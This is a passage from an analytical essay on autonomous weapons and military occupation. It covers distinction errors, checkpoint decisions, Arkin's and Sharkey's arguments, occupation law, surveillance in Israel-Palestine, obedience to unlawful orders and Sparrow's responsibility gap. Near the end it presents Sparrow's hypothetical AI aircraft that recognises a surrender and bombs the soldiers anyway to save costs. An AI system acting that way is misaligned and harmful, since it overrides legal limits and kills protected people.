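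Soldiers with the same error rates would produce the same list of suspects, but they could then ask for a name, look in a bag or talk to a neighbour. If this second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the share of civilians on the list falls from 81 percent to 8 percent. A second look through the same camera isn't independent, because a shovel that looks like a rifle will still look like one a minute later.

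Even at the front, the 0.2 percent figure understates the risk because it includes only civilians. If one fighter in ten is wounded or trying to surrender, and the software can't detect this, about 10 percent of the people it flags are legally protected from attack.

### The law-enforcement standard

Much of what soldiers do among civilians is closer to police work than to battle, especially in occupied territory, where an army has duties towards the inhabitants. Policing has a stricter standard for the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) derives three requirements from a 1979 UN code of conduct and a 1990 set of UN principles. Force must be necessary for a legitimate aim, it must be proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life.

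Proportionality in law enforcement therefore also gives weight to the suspect's life, whereas the battlefield rule gives none to the life of the fighter under attack. An officer who could stop a dangerous man by closing a gate may not shoot him instead.

In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns (2013) observed that armed drones had moved easily from battlefields into other settings, and he expected autonomous weapons to follow. He warned that these weapons would create particular risks of arbitrary killing outside war, because they would have difficulty meeting the stricter rules that apply there.

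In a crowd, a machine could mistake peaceful people for a threat. Human Rights Watch notes that peaceful protesters may push and shove, wear helmets or gas masks, and carry mock weapons to make a point. A weapon that targets people with gun-shaped objects, for example, would select the protesters carrying mock weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil rights, has stated that fully autonomous weapons must never be used to police assemblies.

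### A car that does not stop

Suppose soldiers run a checkpoint on the main road of an occupied town. At dusk, a car passes the stop sign 150 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour and doesn't slow down. It will reach the barrier in about 11 seconds.

The soldiers must first warn the driver. A machine can do this well, with bright lights and a recorded order in the local language, which foreign soldiers may not speak. But the driver also has to understand the warning and know what to do next. Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that their fear of it might register as a threat on its sensors. If the warning makes the driver panic and accelerate, the driver will seem more dangerous.

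The soldiers then have to work out why the car is still coming. The driver may be drunk, dazzled by the low sun, or rushing a sick child to hospital. The brakes may have failed, or there may be a bomb in the boot. A radar would record roughly the same speed in every case. A soldier might see children in the back seat, notice that the driver is pressing hard on the brake pedal, or know there is a hospital behind the checkpoint. The same soldier might also remember yesterday's car bomb and assume every driver is an attacker.

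If the car keeps coming, the soldiers should try the least harmful means that could work, such as lowering a heavier barrier or pulling a strip of spikes across the road. They may shoot at the driver only if those means fail and the car poses an imminent threat to somebody's life. Software could follow this sequence, and might do so more consistently than a frightened young soldier. But it is weak at judging whether the car poses such a threat, because that depends on what the driver intends.

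Good preparation makes the decision easier. If concrete blocks force every car to weave through at 20 kilometres an hour, the soldiers have 27 seconds to decide instead of 11. They can also move back and leave a remotely operated robot at the barrier. A car that can hit only a robot threatens nobody's life, so there is no legal ground for killing the driver unless other people are in danger further on. The robot's main use here is to stand where a soldier would otherwise be at risk, a job for which it hardly needs a gun.

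If the soldiers do shoot, they must treat the injured, comfort the passengers and find out whether the driver was an attacker or a civilian who hadn't seen the sign.

### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known argument for delegating this contact to machines relies on their ability to wait before firing. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers often fire at an uncertain target because hesitating could kill them. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until the target is certain, even if this means losing the robot.

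Arkin adds that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, so it won't kill prisoners in retaliation, as a soldier might after a mine kills a friend. It can combine information from more sources than a soldier can, and it need not force new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what they do and report abuses.

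To put this into practice, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that selects targets and the trigger. It allows a shot only if the shot violates none of the prohibitions that programmers have drawn from the law of war and the mission's rules, and the robot has an explicit instruction to engage such a target. If there is doubt, the robot doesn't fire. Arkin claimed only that such a machine could behave better than people do in some narrow situations, not that it would be perfect.

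Others have taken up the argument. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) acknowledges that today's autonomous weapons are limited but considers them a further step towards "making warfare a less brutal and bloody enterprise". Heller (2023) objects that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, when fear, exhaustion and bias distort the judgement of real soldiers in combat. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also judges machines by comparison with human soldiers rather than by whether they can obey the law in the abstract.

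### The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about human soldiers is an anonymous US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq from August to October 2006. It included the Army's first questions about battlefield ethics. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

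About a third of the troops also said they had insulted or cursed at civilians to their faces, and about 10 percent reported mistreating civilians or damaging property without need. The mistreatment included hitting and kicking, according to the Sun Journal. Dawn's *More Iraq deployment means more mental illness* reports that about two-thirds of Marines and half of soldiers would not report a team member for mistreating a civilian or needlessly destroying property. Fewer than half of the Marines and only slightly more than half of the soldiers would have reported a comrade even for killing or wounding an innocent civilian.

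In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that the troops had seen friends killed and that anger was a normal reaction. This fits Arkin's argument, since more than 60 percent of both groups knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had a casualty in their own team. The official also said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent, or roughly 177 people, who reported mistreatment or needless damage.

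The survey covered units selected because they had seen the most combat, HuffPost reported, so abuse was probably less common in the force as a whole. But some respondents will have left out the worst things they did, even though the survey was anonymous. The 10 percent includes both respondents who hit a civilian and those who broke down a door for no reason.

The survey shows that many soldiers fall far short of the ideal, but it is less informative about autonomous weapons. Most of the behaviour it measured, such as insults, blows and broken furniture, happens when soldiers search houses or question people, and a drone that only attacks does neither. To compare soldiers with machines on Arkin's terms, we would need to know how often each kills someone it should have spared, in similar situations. The survey didn't measure this for soldiers, and measuring it for machines would require testing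 them.

### Sharkey's reply

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lacked three things needed to tell civilians from fighters. Their sensors and vision software were not good enough. The robots also had no usable definition of a civilian, because the law defines civilians as everyone who is not a fighter, and a programmer can't turn that into a list of features. Finally, they lacked the common sense to understand scenes such as children forced to carry empty rifles or insurgents burying their dead.

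An ethical governor would not solve these problems, because it can only apply rules to the description it receives. If the vision software labels the scene "armed man, hostile area" when the camera shows a boy with an empty rifle, the governor may approve the shot without breaking any rule.

The absence of emotion can also work against the victim, because a machine that feels no anger also feels no pity. Human Rights Watch cites people's natural reluctance to kill and argues that compassion helps police officers use no more force than they need. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Heyns repeats the observation that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups", which may be their main appeal to some governments.

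Arkin could fairly reply that pity is unreliable, as the survey shows, and that an army shouldn't have to depend on it. But the part of Arkin's argument that is easiest to accept, that nobody should have to shoot out of fear for their own life, applies just as well to a remotely operated robot, whose operator is also safe and can wait. The case for removing the operator rests on the claims about revenge and better judgement, which are much less certain. Autonomous weapons don't remove the desire for revenge from an army, because a commander who wants it can still choose where to send them.

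### Which objections would better machines answer?

Sharkey's objection about vision is much weaker than it was in 2012. Software now recognises people, postures and objects far better, and language models can explain why a man digging a grave is probably not laying a mine. This progress also makes Human Rights Watch's prediction that machines will never interpret people as well as people do look risky. The prediction rests partly on the idea that a system without emotions can't predict other people's emotions, but a doctor can recognise a panic attack without having one. In 2025 the organisation also saw little prospect of a weapon that could talk a person out of violence. Machines already converse fluently in many languages, so the remaining doubt is whether an armed stranger would trust one.

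Armies lack evidence that this ability holds up through a dirty infrared camera, in smoke, and against an enemy who is trying to deceive the machine. Zinkevych, whose unit took the prisoners in July 2025, raised similar doubts in his interview with Kottasová and colleagues, asking how anyone could be sure that a machine would distinguish friend from foe or that it wouldn't malfunction. Tests could settle much of this, but an enemy who learns which gesture makes the machine hold fire will start to use it as a trick. Armies can tolerate a machine being tricked more often than a soldier, as long as no soldiers are standing behind the machine.

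Some difficulties would remain even if the software were excellent. Sensors may be unable to detect what the driver at the checkpoint intends or why the thief took the weapons. People on the spot often can't tell either, but they can try to find out by stepping into the road, asking a question, or letting the car pass and having someone follow it. A machine could do some of this too, if its owners built it to gather information as well as to attack.

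Another lasting problem is that people could give the machines unlawful orders. A machine that follows lawful orders more faithfully than a tired soldier would follow an order to shoot demonstrators just as faithfully. Engineers could program it to refuse, but the government that buys it would decide whether they do. Better technology makes this objection stronger. It also leaves unanswered the moral claim that letting a machine kill a person violates human dignity, since that claim doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is.

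Surrender also needs someone on the other side who can accept it and look after the prisoner. Ukraine has made accepting a surrender easier without autonomy. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, 404 Media explains, a Russian soldier can send a text message, agree on a time, wait for a drone and follow it out with raised hands. Both sides then know what the signals mean. An autonomous weapon could probably recognise such a signal, but it would still have to spare a soldier who has never heard of the programme and has only a scrap of cardboard to signal with.

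### What a remote operator cannot see

If a soldier's presence helps protect civilians, remote operation may already remove some of that protection. Philip Alston, who held the UN post before Heyns, raised this concern in a 2010 report reproduced in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Drone crews thousands of miles away may know even less about the people they watch than troops on the ground do. Alston also feared that killing through a screen would encourage a "Playstation" mentality.

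But Alston had visited Afghanistan and found that troops on the ground were often badly informed too. They didn't know local customs, or they believed informants too readily, and people died in raids and air strikes as a result. A drone crew at least has hours of video and doesn't have to hurry for its own safety. Operating from a distance therefore means knowing less about some things but also being less afraid, and which matters more depends on the task.

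A camera may be enough for accepting a surrender in open ground. Raised hands are visible from above, and an operator in no danger can wait to see whether they stay up. The Ukrainian cases are also unusually favourable because many Ukrainians understand Russian, so operators could read messages written on cardboard and broadcast orders their enemies understood. A foreign army in a town whose language it doesn't speak would lack this advantage.

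The checkpoint is harder. A robot's camera may show a windscreen reflecting the sunset, and the operator can't lean to one side to see past the glare, hear the engine straining or ask the shopkeeper across the road whose car it is. A microphone, a loudspeaker, an interpreter and a second camera would restore some of these abilities if the army fits them and the link holds. If the picture drops out for three of those 11 seconds, the operator loses more than a quarter of the time available.

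Remote operators also can't take custody of prisoners. They can't search them for grenades or tie a tourniquet, which is why infantry had to be waiting at the end of the road in July 2025. Robots can help move prisoners, however. In January 2026, Ukraine's security service used one to carry a captured Russian soldier away from the front and hand him over to other troops, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026). The law requires captors to move prisoners out of danger as soon as they can. A robot may be the safest way to do this where drones attack vehicles, but nobody is beside the prisoner to notice if he starts to bleed on the way.

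## Can machines run a military occupation?

An army that captures a town has to govern the people who still live there. Under Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, an occupation exists wherever an enemy army has actual authority over territory. Article 43 requires the occupier to do everything in its power to restore public order and safety, and to respect local laws unless absolutely prevented from doing so. Machines can do much of the watching, carrying and record-keeping this takes, but they are much less suited to making decisions about individual inhabitants, the subject of most of the law of occupation.

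### What an occupier owes the inhabitants

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 adds detailed duties towards civilians, some of which are much easier to automate than others.

| Duty | What machines could do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Public order | Watch streets, report fires and fights, announce curfews | Settle disputes, make arrests, decide on force |
| Food and medical supplies | Forecast shortages, drive supplies | Decide who goes first when there isn't enough |
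| Hospitals and public health | Move patients, track outbreaks | Treat patients, work with local doctors |
| Fair trials | Translate documents, search records | Judge, defend the accused, hear appeals |
| Detention for security reasons | Organise files, flag overdue reviews | Decide whom to detain, hear the appeal |
| Respect for persons, family and religion | Record how guards behave | Notice humiliating treatment and stop it |

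Supplying food is the duty a machine could come closest to performing alone. Article 55 requires the occupier to ensure food and medical supplies "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and does not require a human driver. One Ukrainian brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in a month, and that weight of food would feed 20,000 people for the month at half a kilogram each per day. An army with a large fleet of supply robots may have to provide more to the inhabitants than an army without one, because it has greater means available.

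Robots could also take patients to hospital. In its updated 2025 commentary on the Convention, the ICRC sees no reason to deny remotely controlled or autonomous ambulances the special protection that civilian medical convoys have, according to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary*.

Trials are harder to automate. The accused has a right to written charges in a language they understand, to a lawyer who can visit freely, and to an interpreter whom they can reject and have replaced. Translation software could meet some of these requirements, but only if a human interpreter is available when the accused objects to the software. Before passing a death sentence, the court must consider that the accused owes the occupier no allegiance. A few articles specify who must do a job. Women must directly supervise women detainees, and a qualified doctor must run the infirmary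 in an internment camp.

Most of the Convention assumes that people will carry it out. Lewis, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues that international law presupposes human agents, so people must be able to understand and assess any AI that armed forces use, including in detention and humanitarian services. *Outsourcing humanity* (Hackett and Comninos, 2025) sets out the ICRC's view that only people can make legal determinations, though software may inform them. The drafters had no alternative to people in 1949, so their silence about machines arguably proves little. The better argument is that some of the Convention's safeguards don't work unless somebody can explain a decision.

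Internment, the detention of civilians without trial for security reasons, shows why. Suppose software flags a shopkeeper as dangerous because his phone has often been near the phones of two suspects. He could explain that they buy bread from him, but only if he knows why it flagged him. Hackett and Comninos describe a double black box, in which officials may not understand why the software recommended detention and may keep secret whatever they do understand. The Convention gives the shopkeeper a right of appeal and, if possible, a review every six months, but neither helps him much if he doesn't know the reason for his detention.

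Automating these reviews would also save very little labor. If an army interns 5,000 people and reviews each case twice a year, at three hours per review, the reviews take 30,000 hours a year, the work of about 18 full-time officials. That is a small number for a force large enough to hold so many prisoners.

Hackett and Comninos acknowledge that AI could let a camp run with fewer guards and free the rest for combat, but they argue that guards need regular contact with detainees to know what is going on and to maintain trust. A guard who talks to detainees may hear about a fight the day before a camera could detect it. Software designed for another setting can also rest on the wrong assumptions. Prisoners of war are not serving a sentence and should be able to move around their camp, so confining them with a system designed for convicts in a high-security prison would be unlawful.

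Hackett and Comninos suggest "shadow testing", in which the software processes real cases but officials see its output only afterwards. This protects detainees from an untested system. It shows how often the software agrees with officials, but it can't show how often either is right, because nobody can know what an interned person would have done if left free.

### Can drones alone occupy territory?

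Occupation depends on authority, which soldiers can lack even where they are present. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, had to decide which areas Uganda had occupied in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court asked whether Ugandan forces were stationed in an area and had also replaced the Congolese government's authority there with their own.

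The court found that Uganda had occupied the Ituri district, where the Ugandan commander had created a new province in June 1999 and appointed its governor. Uganda was therefore responsible for public order there and had to protect the inhabitants from violence, including violence by other armed groups. Uganda also acknowledged having "administrative control" at Kisangani Airport, but the court found no evidence that its troops' presence there amounted to occupation. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* denies that Uganda was an occupying power even in Ituri.

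By this test, an army that puts a robot with a machine gun at a crossroads does not occupy the surrounding village, any more than the soldiers at the airport occupied Kisangani. That would change if the army started issuing permits and appointing officials.

The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* considered the opposite case, in which authority continues after soldiers leave. Israel had withdrawn its troops and settlers from the Gaza Strip by 2005. The court held that a state can keep control without troops on the ground if it can enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time". Israel still controlled Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and a buffer zone. Its duties under the law of occupation therefore continued, in proportion to its control.

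The opinion also quotes a UN inquiry that listed constant surveillance flights, mainly by remotely piloted aircraft, as a sign of Israel's control of the airspace. But drones were only a small part of the evidence. Control of the population registry, which determined who could get an identity card, probably affected more of daily life than any aircraft.

Neither ruling deals with an army that sends only machines from the start. Suppose robots enter a town after its garrison has fled and its council has stopped working. Remote crews announce a curfew over loudspeakers and decide who may enter or leave, and an infantry battalion is an hour's drive away. This is probably an occupation, because the army is governing through its machines and can send soldiers if people disobey. But an army that only attacks whatever moves beneath its drones, as in the Ukrainian kill zone, is fighting over the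 land without governing it.

Pearce describes the hardest case in *A Binary in Crisis* (August 2025). A state defeats its neighbour's forces from a distance but never invades. It tells the inhabitants of one region to carry on largely as usual, except that its drones will enforce a curfew and it will take over a hospital near the border. The Geneva Convention lets an occupier requisition a civilian hospital only temporarily, and only when it urgently needs to treat military casualties. Pearce thinks this state probably lacks the "effective control" that would make it an occupier, so the rule may not apply to it. The 2024 opinion doesn't resolve this, because it concerned a state that had already established its authority on the ground.

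Pearce therefore proposes that any state exercising key elements of authority over foreign territory should have duties in proportion to its control, whether or not its soldiers were ever there. It is hard to work out which duties follow from how much control. Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, by the law professor Raphaël van Steenberghe, calls this approach to occupation in general "highly controversial", but notes that the ICJ seemed to adopt it in a second opinion in 2025, when the court called Israel an occupying power in Gaza and applied the strict rules on relief supplies. Opinio Juris' *The Janus Face of Effective Control* (2024) warns that the ICJ's loose use of "effective control" could weaken the protection that occupation law gives.

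Linking each duty to a particular power would make the idea easier to apply. A state whose drones enforce a curfew would have to let ambulances through, and one that controls the crossings would have to let food in. It could hardly be required to investigate burglaries in a town where it has no police. Without a rule like this, an army could gain power over a population and avoid responsibility for it by keeping its soldiers at home, and better robots would make that easier. Even a clear rule can be ignored. In *Two years on*, a statement from July 2026, Diakonia complained that the 2024 opinion's finding that Israel's presence was unlawful had gone unheeded.

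### How many soldiers could robots replace?

Occupations need many people. An old planning rule is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, so a territory of 5 million would need 100,000. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, popularised this ratio in the 1990s, citing campaigns such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, and the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeated it. *Full-Auto Teddy Bear* (McLain, 2018) gives "a ratio of 50" as a rule of thumb for occupation, which is the same ratio if it means one soldier for every 50 people.

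How many people robots could replace depends on what those 100,000 people do. For example, guarding 500 towers with two soldiers each, in three eight-hour shifts, takes 3,000 soldiers. With cameras and remotely operated guns, one operator might watch five towers, so three shifts would take 300 operators. The army would also need perhaps 200 technicians and 40 ten-person response teams on each shift, which adds another 1,200 people. The total would be 1,700 people, 43 percent fewer than before.

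The next table applies that saving to all guard duty and makes rough guesses for the other jobs. The division of labour is invented.

| Job | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding towers, fences, bases and depots | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| Checkpoints | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Supply and escorts | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Patrols and police work | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| Detention, courts and dealing with residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
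| Command, intelligence and repairs | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **77,000** |

A quarter fewer soldiers would matter a great deal to any army, but it would still have to send 77,000 people. Cutting the response teams as well would reduce the guards to 5,000 and the total to 65,000, but nobody would be nearby when a camera showed men cutting through a fence.

Experience in Iraq also suggests caution about replacing occupying troops with machines. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, reports that US forces had about 12,000 ground robots there by the end of 2008, but they still had well over 100,000 troops. One model, SWORDS, carried a gun and helped with street patrols, checkpoint security and guarding observation posts. It could not reload itself, and a soldier operated it remotely, so using it moved that soldier out of danger but did not necessarily free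 them for other work.

McLain suggests leaving robot sentries in cleared buildings, at first with a small crew of human handlers and for periods of three days to a week, and argues that they could have prevented or delayed some of the looting in Baghdad in 2003. They could certainly have raised the alarm and lit up the entrance to a ministry. But looters are mostly civilians, and the law-enforcement standard forbids killing someone for stealing a computer. If looters ignored its warnings, a sentry would have needed a harmless way to block the door or soldiers to call.

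McLain would give the robots non-lethal weapons and suggests that the robots could act with less certainty about the target because the weapons' effects are reversible. That lower standard makes sense for locking a gate, but it is harder to defend for using pepper spray in a town, where most people a machine suspects may be innocent and residents could experience its mistakes every week for years.

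In a 2011 study of 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found no support for the ratio of 20 per 1,000 as a threshold for success. A quiet territory may need far fewer people, while a hostile one may resist a much larger force. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a starting point for planning. An army that counted each robot sentry as a soldier could also meet the ratio without having anyone able to take a statement from a witness.

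### Guns and cameras in the West Bank and Gaza

Israel has automated more of its control over a population than any other well-documented occupier. Along the Gaza fence, it installed towers with machine guns that soldiers aim and fire from control rooms.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remotely operated guns along Israel's fence with Gaza, The New York Times reported. Gunmen then broke through in many places and overran a base at Nahal Oz where soldiers monitored the cameras. Poor intelligence and a lack of troops nearby contributed to the disaster, so the attack doesn't prove that the technology was useless. But the technology had allowed the army to guard a long line with few soldiers, too few to respond once the cameras stopped working.

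The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that Israel had installed remotely operated turrets in the West Bank, at the al-Aroub refugee camp and in Hebron. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use software to help track targets. The army said the system saved lives on both sides, while critics feared that it would make firing easier. They could both be right, because a soldier in no danger has less reason to use live ammunition in panic but also has less to lose by using tear gas often. Finding out which effect is greater would require comparing how often soldiers fired, and how many people they injured, before and after the army installed the turrets.

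Face recognition has spread further. In 2021 The Washington Post described Blue Wolf, a phone app that soldiers used to photograph Palestinians. The app then showed a colour indicating whether to detain them or let them pass. Units competed to collect the most pictures. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that a related system called Red Wolf scanned people's faces at checkpoints in Hebron without their consent and added new ones to its database. People it did not recognise could be refused passage, even in their own neighbourhood.

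Automation can also make an occupation less unpleasant. The American broadcaster NPR reported in 2019 that new gates with face recognition had cut the wait to minutes at the Qalandia crossing between Ramallah and Jerusalem, where Palestinians with permits had often queued for an hour or more. An hour saved each working day adds up to about 250 hours a year. But a person whose permit has been cancelled can't argue with the gates, which also make it easier to keep a record of everyone's movements.

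Errors are a particular problem because people pass the same cameras so often. If 10,000 people each pass a camera twice a day, 300 days a year, they are scanned 6 million times. If one scan in 10,000 wrongly matches someone to a wanted person, there would be about 600 false matches a year. These would not be spread evenly, because a man who looks like a suspect may set off the alarm every morning until somebody who knows him corrects the record.

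People may correct a machine's mistake only after it has led to harm. In November 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza picked the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd at a checkpoint. The New York Times later reported that face recognition had led to his detention, and that soldiers beat him and released him two days later. People chose to trust the software's mistaken result and to hit him.

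### Trust, complaints and exceptions

*Robot soldiers can’t replace human soldiers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that soldiers can read body language, adapt to local customs and earn people's trust. It says trust matters even more than finding the enemy when an army faces an insurgency. This has some merit, because a resident who knows where a bomb is buried risks death by reporting it, and may do so only for an officer who has kept promises before.

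An occupying soldier is often a frightened foreigner who doesn't speak the language and goes home after a year. In the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, about a third admitted insulting civilians to their faces, which is unlikely to build trust. An anonymous phone line that understands the local language might get more tips than a patrol, because nobody sees the caller talking to soldiers. Human contact helps when soldiers are well trained and stay long enough for people to know them. An army that provides neither good training nor long tours has a weak case that its soldiers' presence reassures people.

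Software can also take complaints at any hour, translate them and give the complainant a dated receipt, which makes them harder to lose. But a person must have the power to act on them, for example by reopening a road or releasing a detainee. The Fourth Geneva Convention also entitles inhabitants to apply to the ICRC and other outside organisations, and an occupier can't offer its own chatbot instead.

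Exceptions are the hardest cases for an automated system to handle. A curfew rule can easily exempt ambulances, but it may not cover a midwife on her bicycle or an engineer going to restart the town's water pump at two in the morning. A modern language model could listen to the midwife, ask sensible questions and open the gate if the occupier allowed it to. But an official who fears letting in one bomber may set it to refuse every doubtful case. Soldiers face the same fear, and some also sell exceptions or grant them to friends. A practical arrangement would let the machine open the gate but leave any final refusal to an officer who answers within minutes.

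Machines could also protect inhabitants from the people guarding them. According to the ICRC's commentary, cited in the Just Security article, cameras in internment camps may discourage abuse because guards fear that the footage will be used as evidence. The commentary adds that any collection of biometric data must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Cameras deter guards only if someone outside their unit controls the recordings. Otherwise the unit can delete incriminating footage, or the army can keep it secret.

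### A force that never refuses

Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against President Gorbachev collapsed. A machine will carry out such an order unless its owner has set it up not to.

Automation also reduces the number of people whose consent a government needs. Suppose 5,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000 would fire on a peaceful crowd without hesitation. If crushing a protest movement takes 20,000 soldiers, the government will struggle. If 2,000 operators with armed robots can do the same work, it can choose them all from the willing 5,000. Remotely operated weapons are enough for this, even though a person still fires every shot.

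The advantage grows the longer an occupation lasts. Soldiers die, their families lose patience, and the government must keep finding recruits. Keeping 100,000 soldiers in place for ten years on one-year tours takes a million tours, and many of those who return will tell others what they saw or did. A force of machines with a small permanent staff would leave far fewer witnesses and bereaved parents, so voters would have less reason to ask whether the occupation should continue.

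Historically, refusal has been a weak safeguard by itself. Most soldiers obey, and armies made up entirely of people have run some of the most brutal occupations in history. More than 600 Israeli reservists eventually signed a 2002 letter refusing to serve in the occupied territories, but the occupation continued. Occupying soldiers also have less in common with the crowd than the Soviet soldiers in Moscow did, who were facing their own compatriots. The Washington Examiner even counts soldiers' reliable obedience as an advantage over robots, which hackers could turn against their own side.

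Obedience can also protect people. A machine ordered not to fire on a crowd will obey even after a stone hits it, while a frightened platoon may ignore the same order. Under a lawful government, more faithful obedience could mean fewer deaths. But the machines will still be there in ten years, and nobody can know who will be giving the orders then.

Some people in an automated force could still refuse to take part. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, said they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians. Programmers and technicians can refuse too, but they are often easier to replace than an army. When Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, other contractors took over the work.

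Engineers could also design the machines to block certain orders, for instance any order to use force against a crowd that has not been approved by two officers from separate commands. This safeguard would help against a rogue colonel but would do little against a government that controls both commands and can order the engineers to remove it.

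## Who answers for an attack by a machine, and is it wrong in itself?

If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can try the soldier and any officer who gave the order. It is harder to say whom a court should try when an autonomous weapon kills someone it should have spared. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that for some weapons the answer would be nobody, and that this alone makes them wrong to use. Others think a machine should not kill a person even if somebody answers for it afterwards, so better laws could not meet their objection, though they might meet Sparrow's.

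### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine registers the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. In outline, the argument runs:

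1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers, because a machine that learns and chooses for itself may do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commander, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
4. We cannot blame the machine, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
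5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for adults to fully control but too immature to be held responsible. He argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. Killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

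### Do the premises hold?

Some deaths are nobody's fault, and we accept the technology that causes them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a well-built bridge that collapses after rain so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame, and building the bridge was not wrong. They argue that the same could be true of a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred fighters, if it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that risk is as low as technology allows.

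Those conditions are harder to meet than they look. If robots halve the number of civilians killed per attack, but the army attacks three times as often because it no longer risks its own soldiers, civilian deaths rise by half. Also, unlike a bridge inspector, who works for the people who drive over the bridge, the official who approves a weapon works for the army that will fire it at another country.

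Still, the bridge example shows that Sparrow's demand is too strong if "responsible" means "to blame". Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Their objection doesn't apply to the weaker demand that somebody must have a duty to explain the death, compensate the family and correct the weapon. A government can assign that duty before the weapon is used.

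The claim about programmers is sound, but it covers only surprises that proper testing could not have revealed. Sparrow accepts that careless programmers are to blame for the results, and that responsibility passes to the user if the maker has disclosed a known weakness.

The claim about commanders is the weakest. Simpson and Müller argue against it using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, armed abducted children and sent them to fight, and nobody doubts that he was responsible for the people they killed. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, or to a machine that is not quite competent.

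Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. *Killer Robots* accepts that a commander may be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as for a shell that lands off target. By 2016, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow suspected that the argument depended on a richer idea of autonomy than the usual military one. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the journal that published the original paper, calls that paper's idea of an autonomous weapon incoherent. A drone that dives on anything shaped like a truck has no goals of its own, so it cannot relieve its commander of responsibility for the result. Language-model agents that plan their own steps come closer to what Sparrow imagined, but an army that releases one without knowing what it might do makes the same choice Joseph Kony made when he sent children to fight.

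It could still be unfair to hold a junior officer responsible for having to use a weapon whose failures nobody has explained. In that case responsibility belongs with the generals and ministers who bought the weapon and ordered its use. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command offers a way to share responsibility. But Heyns (2017) warns that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

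Sparrow considers whether the machine itself could be punished by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would only replace one person's death with another's. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this premise, but an army hardly needs to settle the question. Withdrawing or retraining a faulty system can prevent more deaths either way, and victims' families will still want to hear from a person.

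### Four legal routes

Suppose a colonel sends a drone to destroy army trucks in an area of 5 square kilometres over half an hour. Jamming is heavy, so the drone will have no link to its operators. Her staff have seen no civilian traffic there for two days, and tests suggest a 5 percent chance that the drone will hit a civilian vehicle. Twenty minutes later it destroys a baker's truck and kills three people.

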